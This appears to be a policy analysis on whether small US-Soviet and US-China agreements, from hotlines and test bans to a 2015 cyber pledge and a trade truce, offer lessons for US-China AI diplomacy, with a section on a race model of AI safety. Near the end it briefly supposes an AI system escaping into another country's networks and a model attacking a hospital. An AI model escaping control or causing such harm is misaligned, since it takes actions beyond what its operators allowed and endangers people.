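In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. McGuire argues that their nuclear talks produced "zero substantive results" before that crisis and two agreements within nine months after it. He expects little from talks on AI, partly because he thinks Chinese leaders have never had a similar scare.

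A hotline between American and Soviet leaders was proposed as early as 1958, without success (Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). In July 1962 the Soviet Union suggested better communications between leaders, but only as part of a package that included a ban on joint military exercises, according to the Federation of American Scientists. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. In December the United States proposed several safety measures that the two countries could adopt as a group or separately. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June. The crisis seems to have persuaded Moscow to stop making a useful small measure conditional on a larger package.

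But McGuire's claim about earlier talks is too strong. In 1959 both countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and let each side inspect the other's stations at any time. Neither had weapons there, so they gave up little. The three nuclear powers also went almost three years without testing, an early case of the parallel action that Sheehan recommends for AI. In spring 1960 they came close to a treaty that would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which it would have suspended for a time. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit that might have settled the remaining points collapsed.

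The 1963 test ban treaty grew out of a draft written before the missile crisis. The US and Britain had proposed that draft in August 1962. Harriman's team worked from it, and the Soviets asked for only two important changes. So the crisis made leaders keener to sign something, and they already had a text. According to the Nuclear Museum, Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that Kennedy was more passionate about a test ban after the crisis. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that with Cuba settled, they could deal with the "far simpler question" of tests.

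Khrushchev also had motives that had little to do with Cuba. He was quarrelling with Mao Zedong over the leadership of world communism, and Harriman reported from Moscow that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that China would be alone in refusing. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he also badly needed relief from the cost of the arms race. The Soviet Union had just finished a huge series of tests. In the Senate debate on the treaty, Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that these tests had probably convinced Soviet scientists that they had reached rough technical parity in many critical areas.

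Fear can also push governments apart. The U-2 incident wrecked one agreement, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a dangerous confrontation over Berlin. China's experience is mixed. In October 1969, after clashes on the Soviet border and hints of a nuclear strike, Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared an attack. The scare helped bring about border talks and a thaw with Washington, but it did not lead to limits on anyone's nuclear weapons.

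The Cuban missile crisis was therefore probably necessary for the hotline and helpful for the partial test ban. It was not enough to produce a full test ban, even though Khrushchev briefly accepted inspections afterward. If AI follows the same pattern, a frightening accident would help the US and China adopt measures that officials had already drafted, but would help much less in agreeing to a cap on AI training that nobody knew how to verify.

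### Kennedy's "experiment"

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave a more hopeful account in his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment". He interpreted the events of 1963 as a trial of reciprocated steps much like those Osgood had proposed in his GRIT plan.

The experiment began on 10 June 1963 with Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington. In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press reprinted the speech, and five days later Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The hotline agreement came within ten days of the speech and the test ban within two months. In the autumn the two countries backed a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and Kennedy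 approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. According to Etzioni, the process then stalled because West Germany objected, an American election was approaching, and the Soviets had begun to offer steps of their own. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his view that Washington risked losing control of the experiment.

The dates weaken this reading. The Soviet Union had accepted the hotline in April, two months before the speech. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* confirms that Kennedy announced the talks in the speech, so Khrushchev had already agreed to receive the envoys. The promise on atmospheric tests also required little of the United States, which had finished a long series of them the previous November. The speech may still have mattered for the treaty itself. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt, and he did not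 publicly endorse a ban that left out underground tests until early July.

Historians also disagree about whether anyone was following a plan. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he did not hear of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind after the speech. Both could be right, since Kennedy may have read the book without telling Bundy. But if Bundy was right that Kennedy planned nothing further, nobody in Washington had prepared the larger, riskier steps that GRIT depends on.

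Bunn adds that the exchange continued under President Lyndon Johnson, with matching cuts in bomb-material production and defence budgets. These cuts were modest and easy to reverse. The events of 1963 are good evidence that a conciliatory gesture can get a quick response when the rival already wants to talk. But the exchange faded before either side had risked much, so it is weak evidence that such gestures build up to deep limits.

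### From the test ban to the missile treaties

The next major agreement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had begun sounding out allies in December 1962, before the test ban was signed. When Harriman raised the subject in Moscow the following July, Khrushchev and his foreign minister showed no interest. They objected mainly to an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, which they feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Negotiations advanced after Johnson let the plan lapse. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, gave both governments another reason to hurry. The test ban helped show that the two governments could sign a treaty open to all countries, but it did not resolve their dispute over the NATO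 fleet.

The link from that treaty to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) is somewhat stronger. Johnson announced the missile talks on the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and the treaty's promise to disarm gave other countries grounds to demand such talks. But the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later delayed their opening until November 1969. By then, both sides could count missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors, and the Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles. No treaty had produced either change. A freeze in 1963 would have locked the Soviet Union in far behind the United States, whereas by 1972 it was ahead in launchers.

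SALT I, which the two countries signed in May 1972, restricted missile defences by treaty and froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*, it left out bombers and multiple warheads, which let one missile hit several targets. By 1975 the United States had put three-warhead missiles into 550 of its silos. They counted as 550 launchers under the freeze but carried 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles.

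The negotiators had discussed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970, but each side added a condition that the other was bound to refuse. The Americans demanded on-site inspection. The Soviets wanted to ban production but allow flight tests, which would have let them catch up in a technology that only the Americans had mastered. Henry Kissinger, who directed the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what the new warheads would mean. The limited agreement shifted competition to what it did not restrict, much as the test ban had moved nuclear tests underground.

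The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed a day before SALT I, had more modest aims and fewer disappointments. American and Soviet warships had been maneuvering dangerously close to each other, and several had collided. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to meet every year to review complaints. SALT did not lead to this agreement, since Washington had already proposed the naval talks in 1968, but both benefited from the same improvement in relations. The navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after the missile talks collapsed in 1983. In 1989 the two countries built on the agreement by extending similar safety rules to forces on land and in the air, but it never limited the size of either fleet.

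The hotline developed in the same way. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, some of them reassuring. In one, Kosygin threatened military action, and Johnson responded by moving a fleet towards the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that a hotline can worsen a crisis as well as calm one. In 1971, eight years after the first agreement, the two governments first wrote down some of the events that each should report, such as missile launches that the other might misread. Like the hotline in 1963, the AI incident channel has a promise to communicate but no public list of what to report.

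The best case for step-by-step progress comes from late in the Cold War. In the Helsinki accords of 1975, 35 countries, including both superpowers, agreed to announce large military exercises in Europe. In Stockholm in 1986, the same countries made the rules stricter and gave each other the right to inspect suspicious military activity. Each country had to accept up to three inspections a year on its territory. Fifteen months later, in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had its own inspections. The treaty also relied on communication centres that the two governments had set up three months earlier to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

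So a minor confidence-building measure did develop into inspection, and inspection made a deep agreement possible. But by then Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy on almost everything. In 1986 he even allowed American scientists to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Without him, the Helsinki rules might never have led to inspection. The earlier agreements gave him tested procedures to use once he had decided to open the country, which probably saved years of negotiation.

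### What has changed since 1963

Some of the conditions that made the partial test ban possible hold today. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev met only once as leaders, in Vienna in 1961. The US and China also both want to keep a dangerous technology from others, as the US and the Soviet Union did. In 1963, though, the US and the Soviet Union most wanted to restrain China. Chinese leaders saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy, and that experience gives China a reason to distrust rules that leading powers write after finishing their own tests.

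Other conditions are missing. No AI accident has brought the two governments close to war, and no single harm from AI frightens parents as radioactive milk did. The larger difference is that AI training is harder for outsiders to identify. Air samples could reveal a nuclear test in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away. A training run inside a data centre is closer to a small underground explosion, because other governments may notice something without being able to tell what it is.

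Releasing a model is the part of AI development most like an atmospheric nuclear test, because any government can examine a model once a company publishes it. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree not to release models with certain abilities, such as designing pathogens, and neither would need inspectors to check the other's compliance. China would find this harder than the United States, given how much its companies rely on open models. Such a rule would reduce the danger from terrorists and criminals, but it would not slow the race, since laboratories could keep building the same models for their own use. A government might also promise its generals more secret work in exchange for their support, as Kennedy did.

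Parity matters more as agreements become more restrictive. In 1963 the Soviet Union had about a seventh as many warheads as the United States and still signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, because the treaty let it keep building. It accepted SALT I's freeze on missile launchers only after it had caught up. China, as the trailing power in AI, might likewise accept a rule on releases now and refuse a freeze on chips. This is a problem for McGuire's strategy of widening the American lead if the goal is a cap like SALT I's. His counterexample is the 1987 INF Treaty, but it came 24 years after the hotline, which is a very long time in AI.

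## How earlier small agreements between Washington and Beijing fared

The United States and China have made narrow agreements since the 1990s, many of them about keeping ships and aircraft from colliding or reaching each other in an emergency. These agreements have a worse record than those between the United States and the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders have repeatedly refused American calls in a crisis, and both governments have broken off talks to punish each other. But a few modest agreements led to larger ones.

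### The maritime talks and the 2001 collision

Admiral Joseph Prueher commanded American forces in the Pacific during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a study for the US Congress, reports that a Chinese naval officer later asked Prueher what had gone through his mind, and he answered, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number". In January 1998 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement.

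The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the United States and China looked like the Incidents at Sea agreement that had served the American and Soviet navies well, but it only arranged meetings about safety. Unlike the earlier agreement, it gave captains no rules for encounters at sea, and it provided no way to communicate in a crisis.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the military held the 24 crew members for 11 days. Prueher, now ambassador in Beijing, had the telephone numbers, but at first neither the foreign ministry nor the military answered. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland 2026) puts the foreign ministry's delay at 12 hours. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010)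 concludes that the maritime agreement apparently did nothing to prevent or resolve the accident.

The two militaries disagreed about whether the American surveillance flights should take place at all. The United States claims the right to fly anywhere more than 12 nautical miles from China's coast, while China objects to surveillance within 200. American and Soviet captains both expected to keep shadowing each other and wanted to avoid collisions. Chinese commanders, by contrast, want the American planes to leave, and safety rules make the flights easier to continue. According to Kan, Chinese officers told the Americans at an October 2010 meeting that another collision would be entirely the United States' fault.

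The maritime talks continued irregularly. The two sides took eight years to arrange their first joint exercise, a search-and-rescue drill. In December 2020 Chinese officers did not join a three-day video meeting, The Diplomat (2020) reported. China's navy blamed the Americans for trying to impose their own agenda.

### Why China doesn't pick up

The Pentagon formally proposed a military hotline in February 2004, and the two governments signed an agreement on one in 2008. An American admiral first used this Defense Telephone Link that May, to discuss flights carrying earthquake relief to Sichuan. Each side has to request a call through several steps, and the other can take 48 hours or more to reply, according to AP.

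Freeman and McFarland describe most of the attempts in this table, which also includes a call to the Chinese president on a separate line. The last row comes from the Department of War's 2025 annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*.

| Crisis or request | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999: American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
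| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the hotline |
| Autumn 2020: Chinese leaders fear an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called and reassured his counterpart |
| August 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their counterparts |
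| February 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused Austin's call |
| Late 2024: no particular crisis | The Chinese military ignored a call request from Milley's successor |

US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, within hours of the US shooting down the Chinese balloon, hoping to explain the action and ease tensions, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China, which insisted that the balloon was a civilian weather craft, declined the call. Its defence ministry said the American use of force had not created "a proper atmosphere" for a conversation, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

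Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for this pattern. Chinese officials cannot speak to foreigners until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days, and a junior officer who spoke sooner could be accused of being under foreign influence. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call might waste. They think hotlines may embolden the Americans, as a seatbelt might embolden a speeding driver.

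Milley's call in 2020 succeeded when Chinese leaders were afraid and wanted to hear what he had to tell them. Unofficial Track II contacts had already told the Pentagon what those leaders feared. Austin's call in 2023 failed when they were angry and did not want the explanation he was offering. This suggests that Beijing answers when the caller has information it needs, though two calls can't establish a rule.

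Even choosing whom to call has caused trouble. In 2021 US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces. Chinese media complained that protocol required Austin to ask for Defense Minister Wei Fenghe, who ranked below Xu, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

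In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol plane near Hainan. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident made American officials more eager to have an agreement ready for the November summit in Beijing. The two defence ministries signed two memoranda, one on announcing major military activities and one on behaviour when ships or aircraft meet.

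The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) makes participation voluntary, and either Washington or Beijing can leave by giving written notice. It names the responsible office on each side and requires a yearly review led by colonels or civilians of similar rank. It began with two modest annexes, one on sharing policy documents and one on inviting observers to exercises, and the two sides could add more.

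At first the talks built on these beginnings. In 2015 the two militaries added detailed guidance on encounters in the air, including which radio frequencies to use, and agreed on rules for the hotline, according to MarineLink. But they had not settled their dispute over US surveillance flights. Chinese officials objected to the flights during the 2014 negotiations, and the Americans told them the flights would continue, the Lincoln Daily News reported.

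Between autumn 2021 and October 2023, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft, more than in the previous decade, according to an article carried by the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. The Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* confirms that the number then fell. The rules for such encounters had not changed, but Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore military contacts. The renewed talks may have reminded pilots of the rules, or Xi may have wanted both the talks and fewer incidents. In either case, the rules seem to have mattered mostly when the leaders wanted to avoid incidents.

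### The talks China cut off in 2022

On 5 August 2022, three days after Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, China cancelled two sets of regular military talks and the maritime safety meetings. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs, according to CGTN's *China announces countermeasures over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022). China cut these off to punish Washington over Taiwan, although several were useful to China as well.

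The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 after a 17-month break. The maritime talks resumed that April in Honolulu, according to VOV World. The Pentagon concludes that China uses military contacts to reward or punish the United States. If talks on AI were suspended for as long, several generations of models would be released before they resumed.

American governments have also interrupted contacts with Beijing. They suspended military contacts after China's killing of protesters in 1989 and restricted them after a US Navy plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided in 2001. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of a Chinese surveillance balloon over the United States.

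### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying, so a Chinese hacker could steal the design of an American fighter jet to help China's air force prepare for war, but not to give a Chinese manufacturer a commercial advantage.

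Unlike most of the other agreements, this one asked China to give up something valuable. American officials believed that Chinese hackers were stealing from American companies on an enormous scale.

Nine months later the American security company FireEye published the most detailed evidence of what had happened. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. These groups broke into networks 262 times from early 2013 to mid-2016. The victims were American in 182 cases and from 25 other countries in the remaining 80. The count includes only cases in which hackers entered a network from outside.

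The number of intrusions active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had tracked about 60 to 70 active hacking groups in 2013, but only 13 broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between the agreement and June 2016. Security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

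But the monthly count had started falling in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It fell again shortly before Xi's visit, perhaps because Chinese officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. So the agreement did not start the decline, though it may have helped sustain it.

FireEye's data also had gaps, because the company saw mainly what happened to its customers, and a group that got better at hiding would drop out of its count just as if it had stopped. But FireEye had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the decline, since it earned money by dealing with attacks. It later cut its revenue forecast for the year by more than $60 million, partly because attacks had become quicker to clean up, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

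The table compares the main explanations for the decline.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | Few intrusions in the months that followed | The decline began more than a year earlier |
| American pressure | The US charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the decline, and threatened sanctions just before the agreement | Only the timing links the charges to the decline |
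| Reorganisation of China's military | Xi was centralising cyber units and stopping officers from using state resources for themselves | The largest change came at the end of 2015, well after the decline began |
| Better concealment or new targets | Some groups turned to targets in Russia and elsewhere in Asia | FireEye found no coordinated change in how the groups worked |

FireEye attributes the decline in Chinese hacking to Chinese reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The timing fits American pressure best, since the charges came right before the decline. But Xi also had his own reasons to bring freelance hackers under control, so the pressure may have worked partly because he already favoured the change. In that case, the agreement would have achieved less than it appeared to, because China had started changing before it signed. This is the selection problem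 that Downs and colleagues describe.

The wording also made violations difficult to prove. In early 2016, one group of hackers collected data about navigation software from an American technology company. Such data could help an air force or a manufacturer, and FireEye could not see who used it. To prove a violation, American officials would have had to show what the hackers intended. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable partly because neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

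In March 2018 the office of the US Trade Representative concluded that China had broken the 2015 agreement on espionage. In July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek further dialogue (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). FreightWaves' *USTR* records that by November the trade office was reporting more frequent and more sophisticated thefts. The trade office was making the case for tariffs, so it had a reason to find violations.

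The charge gained stronger support that December, when the Justice Department indicted two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The department said that since about 2014 their group had been breaking into firms that ran other companies' computer systems, and reaching those companies through them. A count based largely on one security company's customers could easily miss some of these thefts, so better concealment probably explains part of the decline.

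China's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking may have restrained its hackers for a year or two, while China could still avoid the threatened sanctions. Once Washington imposed tariffs in 2018, China had less to lose by stealing. The main lesson for AI is that an agreement like this needs a penalty that a government can avoid by complying.

### What Beijing counts as American bad faith

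Chinese officials, too, accuse the United States of broken promises and hostile acts. In 1982 the United States told China it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, but it has kept selling arms there ever since. American officials reply that the reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. According to Kan, Chinese officers also object to the spy flights, an American law limiting military contacts, and the Pentagon's yearly report on Chinese military power. The United States says the Belgrade bombing was an accident, but many people in China have never believed it.

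In 2013, leaks by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how widely the United States spied on other countries. Chinese state media called the American hacking charges against the five officers hypocritical. The United States objected only to spying that helped companies, but that distinction suited a country whose companies already had the best technology.

The two militaries disagree about whether trust or openness should come first. Chen Zhou, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Science, said in 2011 that Western armed forces want openness first, as a basis for trust, whereas China's want trust before they open up. American plans for small steps usually begin with sharing information, which Chinese officers can see as a demand that the weaker side reveal its weaknesses first.

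### Two sequences that went further

The November 2014 summit also produced a climate announcement, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *US, China Agree on Military Protocols* (2014). Obama said the United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025, and Xi said China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Thirteen months later, nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target, as the United States and China had done. The announcement showed other countries that the two largest emitters were willing to act, though it did not cause the agreement by itself.

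Obama and Xi had already taken an even smaller step in June 2013, when they agreed to work together on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. In 2016 governments turned that aim into binding limits through an amendment to the Montreal Protocol.

Neither country's climate target depended on the other's. China wanted cleaner air and a larger renewable energy industry anyway, so it kept its target when Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. China suspended climate talks in 2022, but that did not cancel either government's domestic policies. This is the best precedent for the parallel action that Sheehan recommends on AI. It also has the same weakness, since each government promised roughly what it was already willing to do.

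In April 2025 American tariffs on many Chinese goods reached 145 percent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 percent. In May the two governments agreed to a truce that lowered both for 90 days. They extended it by another 90 days in August, by a year that autumn, and by two months in September 2026.

Negotiators have added to the truce. A joint Board of Trade began work during the September 2026 summit, and the two sides are preparing to cut tariffs on goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, according to ABC News. China also agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Much of this only repairs damage the governments did to each other in 2025. American officials still want larger shipments of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need.

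The truce nearly collapsed in autumn 2025. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. Beijing saw this as a betrayal of the trade talks and announced sweeping controls on rare earths ten days later. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. By November both governments had suspended the new measures for a year.

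The truce survived because each side could hurt the other badly and quickly. A factory manager notices within weeks when rare earths stop arriving, and an importer notices a new tariff the same day, so neither government has to trust the other or guess at its intentions.

### What the lasting agreements had in common

This record suggests four tests for a small agreement. Both governments should benefit even if they distrust each other, and each should be able to see whether the other is complying. The agreement should be able to survive a quarrel over Taiwan or trade. Specific officials on each side should be responsible for answering the other government.

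| Agreement | Benefits both without trust | Compliance visible | Survives other quarrels | Officials who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime talks, 1998 | Partly | Yes | No | At meetings only |
| Military hotline, 2008 | Only in some crises | Yes | No | No |
| Encounter rules, 2014 | Partly | Yes | Poorly | Offices, but not in a crisis |
| Trade secrets, 2015 | While sanctions threatened | Poorly | No | Only in periodic talks |
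| Climate targets, 2014 | Yes | Mostly | Fairly well | Less important |
| Trade truce, 2025 | Yes | Yes | So far | Yes, the chief negotiators |

The first test looks the most important. The climate targets and the trade truce, the two agreements that went furthest, clearly pass it. Visibility alone is not enough, since everyone can see when China leaves the telephone unanswered, yet China has faced few consequences for doing so. No agreement was fully protected from politics, but the climate targets lasted better than the climate talks because each government could keep working towards its targets without a meeting. Six cases are too few to prove any of this, especially as the tests were drawn from those same cases.

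Quiet, regular contact between Washington and Beijing has survived open hostility before. From 1955 their ambassadors met in Geneva and later Warsaw, although neither government recognised the other. The talks were often little more than shouting matches, and by some counts Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons eight times in the 1950s. Freeman and McFarland nevertheless credit the talks with lowering the risk of war at several decisive moments.

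### How the AI understandings measure up

The statement on humans in military decisions would probably last, because it requires no meetings that either side could cancel. But compliance would be even harder to see than with the promise on trade secrets. Private companies could find hackers in their customers' networks, but nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer really considered a machine's advice. The words "involved" and "major" would also cause the same kind of dispute as "knowingly" did in 2015. The statement would be easier to check if the two militaries explained which decisions it covers and how their officers approve them, though neither may want to reveal that much.

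The incident channel offers more mutual benefit. A government whose AI system had escaped into the other country's networks would be calling with information the other side badly needed, much as Milley was in 2020. But if American officials called to ask whether a Chinese model had attacked a hospital, they would be closer to Austin's position in 2023, demanding an answer while Chinese leaders were still deciding what to admit. Kimmel warns that the AI channel could go unused for the same reason as the military hotline.

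The channel does worse on the other three tests. Either government could hide an accident, a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could stop communication through the channel, and neither side has named the officials who would answer it. Andrade suggested in China Focus that a channel needs only one empowered official on each side. The Chinese official would need advance permission to reply before the leadership had met.

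Written messages might make this easier. Freeman and McFarland describe the risk expert Christian Ruhl's proposal for a text-only hotline on which a junior official could confirm receiving a message without formally answering it. For AI, a first message might state only which system had failed, what it could reach and whether its operators had stopped it. The two governments could also exchange test messages every week. If one side stopped acknowledging them, the other would find out and could complain before an accident happened.

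## Whether step-by-step bargaining could slow an AI race in time

Small agreements that led to larger ones usually took years to do so. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline 24 years before they agreed to destroy missiles under each other's inspection. AI developers release stronger models every few months, so even a sensible sequence of small steps could finish too late. The value of such a sequence depends on which dangers the early steps reduce and how soon the later steps can follow.

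### Accidents, fears and limits

A small agreement might prevent accidents, correct each country's exaggerated fears about the other, or limit AI development itself, depending on which commitments on the scale it includes.

An exchange of testing methods could prevent accidents, because a laboratory with a better test can find a dangerous ability before it releases a model. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, for instance by letting the other country shut an escaped system out of its networks. Neither delays a developer much longer than a test takes.

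Dialogue, advance notification, shared testing methods and declarations of computing power give each government information about the other. If American officials feared a secret Chinese data centre that did not exist, they might hurry less after seeing a credible count of China's chips.

Only verified limits would directly restrict what each country builds. Advance notification might delay a project by a few weeks if the developer had to wait for a reply. The understanding on military decisions covers how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to make AI more capable.

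Everything the two governments agreed on in 2026 could at best prevent accidents or correct mistaken fears. Whether correcting those fears would slow the race without agreed limits depends partly on what each side learns.

### A race in which the winner's safety decides the outcome

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

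The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Suppose a careful team has skill of 1.5 and safety of 0.9, for a score of 0.6 (skill minus safety). A rival with skill of only 1.2 can win by cutting its safety to 0.4, for a score of 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent, and the careful team's precautions do nothing to reduce it.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

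The effect of information is easiest to see with two teams that know each other's skill. Call the leader's advantage in skill *d*, its safety *s* and the enmity *e*. To catch up, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − *d*, which is then also its expected payoff from winning. If it stays behind, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Catching up is therefore worthwhile whenever

```
s − d  >  s(1 − e),   which means   s  >  d/e
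```

The leader can choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, and still stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses safety of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows safety of 0.6.

Teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, are more cautious because they never find out that the race is close. If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams take more risks and strong ones can be more careful. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams. The higher the maximum skill, the more ability matters relative to cutting corners.

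| Enmity | Maximum skill | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, but governments cannot return to it. They already know a lot about their own laboratories and less about their rival's, so talks would move them from the fourth column towards the fifth. That move makes disaster more likely in two of the four rows, and less likely only when enmity is moderate and cutting corners brings a large advantage.

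Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share what they know about capabilities in that situation, but keep it secret when enmity is high or skill matters more. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams may need to reach an agreement.

### When information calms a race

By contrast, Sheehan supports talks so that each government learns more about its rival's safety practices and does not assume the worst. A column in Jewish World Review calls this goal "mutual visibility" and describes it as achievable, unlike trust.

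The two arguments concern different information. The race model is about information on skill. Each team in it correctly works out how careful its rivals will be, so there are no exaggerated fears for talks to correct. Sheehan's argument is about information on safety, which he thinks leaders are likely to get wrong.

Underestimating a rival's safety can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two laboratories have equal skill, and one believes that its rival's safety is 0.2 when it is really 0.8. To get ahead, it would think it had to cut its own safety below 0.2. If it knew the truth, it could win with safety just under 0.8, and the risk of disaster would fall from about 80 percent to about 20 percent.

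But the rival can make the same calculation and cut its own safety a little further, and the race begins again. Accurate information eases the pressure to race for long only if something else keeps the two from undercutting each other. That could be a moderate level of enmity, or precautions that take so little time that nobody gains much by skipping them. A week of testing for biological dangers might be short enough, but a six-month delay would not be.

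Sheehan's case also depends on how exaggerated the fears are. The same column cites the research group Concordia AI, which reported that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. That increase would give any American official who thought nobody in China worked on the subject reason to reconsider. But papers do not show what companies do before a release, and Sheehan describes technical research on frontier safety as a newer field in China than in the United States.

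Governments can share safety methods without revealing everything about capability, but the two overlap. Describing how to test a model for hacking skills reveals fairly little, but sharing the model's score reveals how skilled it is, which is the kind of disclosure that worries Armstrong and colleagues. In a bitter rivalry, exchanging methods therefore looks safer than exchanging results.

Companies already guard such results closely. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster. If Anthropic will not show this evidence to the American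 public, the US government would find it hard to share it with China.

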